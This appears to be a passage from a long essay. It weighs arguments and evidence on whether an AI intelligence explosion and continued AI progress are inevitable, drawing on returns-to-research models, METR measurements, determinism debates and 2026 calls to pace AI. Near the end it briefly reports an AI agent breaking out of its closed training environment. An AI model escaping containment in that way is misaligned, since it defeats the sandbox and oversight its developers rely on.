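The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His version has three premises and a conclusion.

1. There will be AI as intelligent as people.
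2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any person will follow.
3. If that happens, there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. There will therefore be AI far beyond human intelligence.

Chalmers made each premise conditional on nothing preventing the step. Wars, lack of interest or deliberate bans could prevent it. His argument therefore relies on feedback but, unlike Vinge's, does not claim that the result is inevitable.

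The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. The 25th successor is then more than ten times as intelligent as the first machine, and the 73rd more than a thousand times. But if each percentage gain is only four fifths of the one before (10%, 8%, 6.4% and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 63%.

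Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing helped design the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but doubts claims about what would happen next. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad thinks that expecting such extraordinary growth requires a great deal of evidence, and that the hypothesis's leading defenders have very little.

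The Turing example comes from the early days of computing, when many easy improvements were still available. Thorstad doesn't deny that design ability may have grown quickly then, but Chalmers needs evidence that it would keep growing through many rounds of self-improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design computers, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design one.

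According to Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom claimed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If so, smarter designers would have produced even faster growth. But chipmakers' research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the doubling is not evidence of what constant effort can do.

One of Thorstad's other objections is that research gets harder as the easiest discoveries are used up. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. AI systems doing research might have better memories than people, but the remaining discoveries would be just as hard to make. Even a small decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

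This does not decide the matter on its own, because the number of AI researchers may grow faster than each one's productivity falls.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck could slow the whole process. By Amdahl's law, if only nine tenths of an algorithm's running time can be sped up, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. New chips require mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that companies could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Defenders can accept this and still expect an upheaval, because a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI research into a year. The objection is much stronger against Bostrom's scenario in which intelligence reaches infinity in eighteen months.

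Finally, Thorstad doubts that more computing power brings a proportionate increase in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call the newer computers 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

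This result depends partly on the scale, because linear gains in Elo rating correspond to exponential gains in the odds of winning. Defenders can also avoid measuring intelligence, since the models Ord describes require only more AI labour at the same level of ability. But these models give little support to Chalmers's comparison with the mouse, because a huge number of ordinary researchers is not the same as one superintelligence.

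### Returns above and below 1

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating if AI improved its own software, with no new chips. The answer depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Researchers can measure this with *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

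Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that their work never overlaps, and that the first doubling of cumulative effort takes a year. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If *r* is 1.5, the systems are now 2.8 times as efficient, so they finish it in less than a year. If *r* is 0.5, they are only 1.4 times as efficient and need more than a year. For simplicity, the table assumes that the systems become more efficient only at the end of each doubling.

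| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of cumulative effort | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Efficiency after four doublings | 64 times the original, after 31 months | 4 times the original, after 87 months |

AI improves itself in both columns, so knowing that each generation helps build the next is not enough to tell which column describes the world.

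To estimate *r*, researchers usually divide the growth rate of efficiency in some field by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, *r* is 2. Eth and Davidson estimated a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli lists other published estimates, with central values of 1.89 for language models, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 0.83 for chess programs. The uncertainty is large, and one of the vision estimates ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for both a rapid explosion and a quick slowdown.

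These estimates may also be too high, because AI companies bought far more computing power during the same years and researchers used much of it to test ideas. If half the efficiency gains in language models came from the extra experiments, the return to researchers' own work would be about 0.95, just below the threshold, instead of 1.89.

### Whether AI researchers would have to wait for chips

AI researchers usually test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of them might have to wait to use the chips. But they could also use the chips more carefully, by running smaller experiments or choosing better ones. Which effect is larger depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution between the two.

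In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research, using data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two models and got opposite results. In one, labour and computing power substitute for each other easily, so a fixed stock of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion. In the other, they are strong complements, so extra researchers would be of little use without extra chips.

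The models differ in how they count computing power. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much per researcher. Suppose also that the computing power needed to train the largest AI models grows 100-fold over the same period.

| Invented example | Counted in calculations | Counted in full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
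| Cost relative to a salary | falls to a tenth | rises tenfold |
| Amount per researcher | rises 100-fold | does not change |
| Implied elasticity | 2 | 0 |

In the left column, the company buys far more of something that has become cheaper. In the right column, each experiment costs ten times as much, but the company still runs as many per researcher as before, as if it could not do without them. Both columns describe the same purchases, so we can't tell from the accounts alone which is right. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models.

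A new method may improve large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones four times as efficient. A company that compared its old and new methods only at today's scale would credit its researchers with gains that depended on buying more chips. Davidson accepts that this counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. His argument is about measuring past progress, though, and even a perfect measurement would not show how long a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips.

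It is also unclear how much of the past progress came from better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. AI systems can help select and write training data, but they can't produce more human writing. However, the tests were far smaller than a leading company's training runs, so they would have missed most of the benefit of methods like the one in Davidson's example.

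### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, objects to a different part of the standard model, its treatment of research labour as a single quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading scientist. He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

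Greater AI efficiency alone can raise research output only up to a limit, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't. In Tadepalli's baseline, infinitely efficient AI raises output about sixfold if it can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do nine tenths. If one task could not replace another at all, the limits would be twofold and tenfold, and the tenfold limit is Thorstad's bottleneck.

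Capability alone fails because a fixed supply of chips limits how much work AI can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work, so its total output cannot exceed that of 2,000 researchers.

Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. Returns to efficiency are easier to estimate. Tadepalli combined four estimates of how quickly AI's computing needs fall for the same results, and found that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, in logarithms, is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

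Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli measured AI capability using METR's data on how long a task AI can complete. He assumed that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. Based on his estimate of how researchers divide their time between short and long tasks, each doubling of this cutoff lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. He attributed 46% of the past increase in task length to better software and excluded the rest, which he attributed to more computing power.

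Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Returns to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. In another 37% only efficiency falls short, in 7% only capability does, and in 7% both do. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

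Efficiency matters most to whether an explosion occurs. It has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. At the central estimate, cutting the returns to efficiency by only about 6% would prevent an explosion, so the estimate can't support much confidence either way.

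Tadepalli models computing power only as a way to run AI researchers. He leaves out the chips needed to train new models and run experiments, so a company in his simulations never has to wait for either. The 49% therefore rests on the assumption that Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic answer is wrong. Like Eth and Davidson, he also compares progress with the growth of research staff during years when computing power was growing too, so both estimates of returns could be too high.

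Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it may be. The model would treat AI that chose research directions better than any human as only more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect such judgment to drive an explosion. A few tasks also always remain for people, so the model never reaches full automation. Tadepalli thinks a world in which AI did all the research would need a different model.

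### Faster work at the laboratories

Direct measurements of how AI affects programmers' speed have changed quickly. In a randomized trial, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which more recent models speed programmers up.

By mid-2026, Anthropic was reporting that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. That does not mean they did eight times as much research, because when code takes less effort to write, people also write code that was not worth writing before. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding tools alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. A company's overall progress could rise by less, since researchers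 also spend time waiting for experiments and deciding what to try.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document was worded less confidently, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question so far. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5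 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tests also had clear right answers, so progress may have been slower on work without them.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, a pace that rose from 1 to 1.9 would have reached only about 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress at Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

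The blogger nostalgebraist (2024 onward), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a different cause, the training of models to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced these reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have contributed much. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

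This explanation fits the public scores at least as well as METR's does. METR had also seen internal evidence and agreed that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The two explanations imply different patterns of progress over time. A new training method raises the pace once, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should raise it again with each generation.

### The break in pretraining loss

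In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, before developers train it to solve problems and follow instructions. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki argued that companies should use this measure to compare their progress and set common safety standards.

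In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between fell by about 2% a year at first and then by about 14%.

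Part of the contrast comes from how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small, and partway through the record it changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may have affected the scores.

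*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment, offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have helped. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing power kept growing. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply those improvements and the added computing power at once. If both of METR's slopes held from late 2022 to late 2026, the average fall was about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate and a third of the recent one. On gw's account, this average is a better guide to the underlying pace than either slope.

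Loss falling seven times as fast also doesn't mean that AI capabilities improved seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning.

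Capability indexes do not show the 2026 break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to some models gaining more than others from writing longer answers, an effect that the indexes capture but the loss does not. The loss data therefore support a real burst of progress in one stage of training at one company, but they don't show its cause.

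### Spending or AI's own work

Progress can speed up because companies buy more chips, hire more people or pay for better data. It can also speed up because AI does more of the research. Only the last is the loop that Good described, although the other three can produce the same curve on a chart.

At the rate Tadepalli uses, hiring doubled research staff at the leading companies about every ten months. If AI suddenly doubled every researcher's output, the gain would equal about ten months of hiring. If hiring stopped, AI would have to double total research effort every ten months just to maintain the old pace of growth. For this to count as the software explosion that Eth and Davidson describe, the stock of chips would also have to stay fixed.

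The evidence from Anthropic falls well short of that. It suggests that AI has raised the pace of progress once, by perhaps 60%, while the company kept buying chips. That is a large effect, much larger than anyone could have shown in 2024, when Thorstad complained about the lack of evidence. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a 60% increase could come from a loop with returns above or below 1, since AI speeds up research in both cases.

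To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how much progress each new model adds when staff and computing power are held constant. Companies could measure this by giving similar teams the same chips and different generations of AI. They could also publish how much each improvement in their algorithms helps at different scales, which would address Davidson's question as well. Outsiders can check very little of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

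## Whether technology pushes itself forward

High returns to research would make AI progress accelerate only while companies kept paying for chips and experiments. The claim that they could not decide to stop is a separate one, and it usually relies on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

This view holds that technology shapes society and that people have little choice about which technologies they develop. A person can accept either claim without the other. *Water Above the Ocean*, a blog post by a self-described technodeterminist, defends the first claim. Rice farming, for example, needs irrigation, which somebody has to pay for and control. That could be true even if people chose freely whether to grow rice. The idea that technological progress is inevitable depends on the second claim.

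### Destiny, wants and waves

Fisher and Severini quote Kurzweil calling the singularity our "destiny" in 2001, and in an essay that year he predicted that progress "will literally get out of our control". He describes a feedback loop in which better tools speed up the making of still better ones, but nothing in that loop prevents people from breaking it. Kurzweil came close to granting this when he argued against relinquishment, the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that people give up research into the most dangerous technologies. His objection in *The Singularity Is Near*, that only a totalitarian government could enforce relinquishment broadly, is a reason to think that stopping would do too much harm, not that it is impossible.

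Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* (2010) treats all the world's technology as one system, the "technium", with tendencies of its own. Kelly uses "want" in the sense that a plant wants light, without implying conscious desire. He argues that each invention makes certain others possible, while physics allows only a few designs to work, so inventors keep arriving at the same things. He thinks electric lighting was bound to come, but that accident and choice helped determine details such as the shape of Edison's bulb.

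Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, compares technologies to waves in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Fisher and Severini find two explanations for exponential growth in the book. Sometimes it seems to be simply a property of technology. Elsewhere Suleyman attributes it to ordinary causes, such as demand, falling production costs, and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. The ordinary causes are much more useful because each suggests something a government could change. Suleyman himself proposes ways to contain dangerous technologies, which would be pointless if technology were beyond control.

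The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, wrote of following the "will of the universe". They drew on the idea from physics that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and use up more of it, and they expected growing, more intelligent civilisations to continue this tendency. But a nuclear war would also release a great deal of energy very quickly, so the tendency alone is not enough to predict whether civilisation will produce superintelligence or end in ruins.

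The start-up Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, made the most direct claim that technology pushes itself forward. *The future of AI is already written* (2025) calls the future of civilisation "predetermined by hard physical constraints" and by economic incentives that nobody can avoid. It argues that inventions appear once the conditions for them exist, and that incentives then lead people to use them. The essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, whose course people can delay but not change. Engineers dam and divert streams, so the comparison needs an argument that nobody could do the same with AI.

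In *Technocalvinism*, Drago sums up Mechanize's attitude as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them". He replies that people can speed up some technologies relative to others even if they cannot stop technology in general. For instance, a society might fund tools that assist workers before tools that replace them. *Water Above the Ocean* adds that Mechanize gives only a paragraph and a half to its claim that the automated world would be very good. Even an inevitable outcome could be bad, and people would then have reason to delay it.

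### What the word hides

The historian Leo Marx thought that the word "technology" encourages this way of thinking. *Shells and peripherals* quotes his claim, from a 2010 essay, that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen". The general term is modern, and the naming of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to make it common. Marx objected that people now treat the concept as an all-purpose cause, which relieves citizens of difficult decisions.

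Fisher and Severini make a similar complaint about Suleyman, who in their view turns technology into "a Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate". A simple check is to replace "technology" with the people involved. "Technology wants faster chips" becomes "companies want faster chips because their customers will pay for them", which makes it obvious that customers could stop paying. The check shows whose decisions a forecast depends on, but not whether customers will stop paying.

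The political theorist Langdon Winner took the feeling of lost control more seriously. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. A school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests may come to value whatever those tests can measure. Nobody forces the school to do this, but after a few years its teachers, budgets and timetables all depend on the software. On Winner's account, technology seems to run itself because people have stopped making decisions about it, which he later called sleepwalking.

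Better decisions might still leave most people with little say. *human agency at stake* responds to a critic of Mechanize who argued that small groups and even individuals can change the course of history. If so, a few powerful people may have control, leaving everyone else in much the same position as under determinism.

### Laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked historicism, by which he meant the attempt to predict history by discovering patterns or laws behind it. He argued that a trend differs from a law because it depends on conditions that may change. His example was population growth, which could continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968 and then fell because families chose to have fewer children.

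Popper also argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. The argument works well against detailed forecasts of future inventions but less well against forecasts of cost, since a forecaster can expect solar panels to get cheaper without knowing what the next improvement will be. The forecaster still has to assume that people will keep making solar panels.

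Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accused Kurzweil of historicism in 2020. Snooks argued that Kurzweil's models could not support his conclusions because they fit curves to the past without explaining what drives change. But Snooks wanted a better model of long-run history, and Popper would have objected to that model too if it was meant to show where history was going.

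### How large systems gain inertia

The historian Thomas Hughes used "technological momentum" to mean something weaker than inevitability. He thought that people can shape a technical system fairly easily while it is young, but that it becomes harder to redirect once it has factories, and trained engineers, investors, regulators and customers who would lose something if it changed. In the terms used here, this is persistence with a social cause.

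In a 1969 article, Hughes traced how this happened in the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia by combining gases at very high pressure. It built large plants and trained specialists to run them. After the war the same people looked for other uses for their skills, first making methanol and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s their petrol cost far more than ordinary petrol, because oil was cheap and demand had collapsed. IG Farben, which BASF had joined, had invested too much to give up easily. In December 1933 it signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed a price for its synthetic petrol.

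High-pressure chemistry didn't make that contract inevitable. The company could have taken its losses, and a different government might have refused to pay. Hughes's idea explains why stopping had become so expensive, and it suggests that AI will be harder to redirect once investors, power companies and armies have built their plans around it. But it doesn't support a belief in permanent acceleration, because the same investments can keep a system on an old method long after a better one appears.

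### Competition as a filter

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, proposed a different mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He accepted that people make choices, but argued that military and economic competition limits which choices last. Groups that adopt more effective technologies tend to outproduce or conquer the others, and the survivors copy them, even if no individual wants the result. Personal preferences may decide everything in one town over a few years, but competition has much more time to work over centuries and across continents.

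In the late sixteenth century, Japanese armies used firearms on a scale that few countries could match. After the wars ended and the Tokugawa shoguns limited foreign contact, gunmaking declined for about two hundred years but never disappeared. American warships arrived in 1853, and within decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Its rulers could neglect firearms as long as no rival threatened them.

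Dafoe's account comes closer than the others to justifying talk of inevitability, but it also shows the limits of such talk. Competition favours a technology only if adopting it gives an advantage and rivals cannot agree to do without it. Competition can also favour things that nobody likes. If every company in an industry cuts safety testing to keep up with the others, they may all end up worse off, with none of them ahead.

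### The chip industry's timetable

Moore's law allows a test of these ideas, because chipmakers planned around the trend. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that steady technical improvement can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers put their effort where they expect progress, and that effort produces it.

The planning was explicit. A new generation of chips needs lenses, light sources, chemicals and testing machines from many companies, all in the same year. Suppliers lose customers if they finish late, and have nobody to sell to if they finish two years early. In the early 1990s the US industry therefore began publishing a shared roadmap, which became international by the end of the decade. Its tables listed the performance each component would need in each future year and marked in red the targets nobody yet knew how to reach. A company that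 expected its rivals to meet the schedule had to meet it too. Some tried to beat it, and in the late 1990s the time between generations fell from about three years to two.

But companies did not meet every target in the roadmap. The 2001 edition projected that the fastest parts of a processor would run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010. Heat prevented this, and most processors sold that year ran at less than 4 gigahertz. Shared expectations helped companies solve solvable problems at an agreed pace, but could not remove physical limits.

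MacKenzie had found a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of the guidance systems that track a vehicle's position from its own movements. Missile guidance became steadily more accurate because the US armed forces kept paying for greater accuracy. Airliners used closely related equipment, but airlines were content with an error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight, so their suppliers concentrated on cost and reliability. If accuracy had been improving regardless of demand, it should have improved in airliners too.

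This evidence favours the view of IBM's Randy Isaac, who saw Moore's law as a set of industry goals, over that of Kurzweil, who saw it as one case of a deeper law of evolution. It also explains how a trend can feel inevitable to everyone inside an industry. The schedule existed only through chipmakers' joint plans and spending, but no chipmaker could safely abandon it alone.

### Inventions that arrive twice

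Simultaneous invention is better evidence for inevitability. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed separate patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones even if Bell had never lived. Ten years later, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same cheap way to make aluminium. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently.

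The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 such cases, and the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared them with a simple model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples get picked by several people and others by nobody. If the average number of people per apple is *m*, the share of apples that exactly *k* people reach for is

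*m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

With *m* at 1, the model comes surprisingly close to Merton's count.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Price's model, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 368 |
| One | not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |

Price chose the total of 1,000 to fit the data, but the ratio of doubles to triples does not depend on that total. The ratio is 3/*m* in the model and 3.5 in Merton's cases, so *m* is about 0.85.

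The model that explains why simultaneous discovery is common also implies that people miss more than a third of the available discoveries in any given period. If an average of five people were looking for each discovery, they would miss fewer than 1%. How inevitable a discovery is therefore depends on how many people are looking for it, and governments and companies decide much of that when they set research budgets. The model is crude, since scientists read the same journals and do not search at random. Lists of multiple discoveries also favour famous ones, which many people were trying to make.

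This isn't enough to support Mechanize's argument, because discovering a technology doesn't guarantee that people will adopt it or keep using it. Engineers in the Soviet Union, in the United States, and in a joint British and French project all designed supersonic airliners in the 1960s, but by 2004 nobody was flying passengers in one.

### Technologies that people stopped

Airlines retired Concorde mainly because of cost and noise, but politicians had already reduced its chances of success. Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later US regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land. The Soviet airliner carried passengers for only about seven months. Countries that gave up lost mainly prestige, so competition did little to sustain the technology. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the American ban, which fits the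 view that prohibitions only cause delay.

Countries have made different choices about nuclear power. Austria built a nuclear power station but never switched it on because 50.5% of voters rejected it in 1978. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in 2023. France came to rely on nuclear power for most of its electricity, and China is still building reactors. Voters could reject nuclear power in their own country, but their decision did not determine whether the technology survived elsewhere. Rising costs also played a part, so not every cancelled reactor is evidence of a political choice, although some of those costs came from stricter safety rules, which are also a choice.

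Human cloning has stayed off limits for longer than many people expected. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese researchers reported cloning monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries have banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has produced a confirmed case. Dafoe's mechanism would predict this, because a country gains almost nothing by cloning people. The procedure also failed so often that few doctors would have tried it on women. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts.

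Biological weapons are a harder test, because governments did expect an advantage from them. The United States gave them up in 1969, and a treaty banning them took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme into the largest ever built. The treaty had no inspectors, and Soviet leaders apparently assumed the Americans were cheating too.

Defenders of inevitability can reply that all these technologies will spread eventually, but without a date that prediction can never be proved wrong, because they can count any missing technology as late. Delay may also be all that people want, since a country that postpones a dangerous technology for thirty years gives its scientists that time to make it safer.

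AI differs from most of these cases in ways that support the determinists. Many companies and governments expect large gains from it, and copying software is much easier than building a reactor. The closest case is biological weapons, where restraint failed because neither side could check what the other was doing.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called coming technological change "unstoppable" in a 2021 essay that Fisher and Severini cite. In 2026 he began to argue for slowing it down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its model training. Altman said afterwards that companies might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed a petition for coordinated pacing and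 compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

By September, leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the AI race to slow down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, blamed commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

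In January, according to Quartz, Amodei described the transition to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". He also seems to believe that people can still choose how it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for "deliberate choices" about superintelligence but also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits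 could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by how well a model predicts text. It has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to companies that didn't.

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's scores on the measure and offering to work on shared measures, because he thinks companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on the measure, and thought a complete system of pacing would have to make up for them. The measure does not cover reinforcement learning, so a company could respect the limit and still improve its models by putting more effort into that later stage of training. Competition would then continue there, even if every company kept its promise.

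These companies have shown that they can slow down or stop, at least briefly, even while competing with one another. In September, according to Constantin, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has also delayed training, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But a company that loses ground to its rivals with each pause will probably not pause often.

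The table uses invented payoffs to show how this pressure works. Companies A and B each decide whether to pace themselves or race, and each number is A's payoff.

| A's choice | If B paces | If B races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when winning alone looks safe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when winning alone looks dangerous | 2 | 1 |

If winning alone looks safe, A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Good intentions don't solve it, but a penalty of more than 1 for racing would, if it applied to both companies.

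If winning alone looks dangerous, A's decision depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose A thinks B will pace with probability *q*. Pacing then gives A an average payoff of 3*q*, and racing gives 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Pacing is better whenever *q* is above one half. A company that considers the race inevitable sets *q* at zero and races. If B reasons the same way, both companies race, as each expected.

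Fisher and Severini wrote in 2025 that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe that it is. This argument applies fully only when winning alone looks dangerous, because in a true prisoner's dilemma companies race regardless of what they believe about each other.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. If they and their rivals all mean this, they are closer to the bottom row of the table, and they mostly need confidence in one another. Inspections could provide that confidence, but Altman and Brockman do not name an inspector in their proposal.

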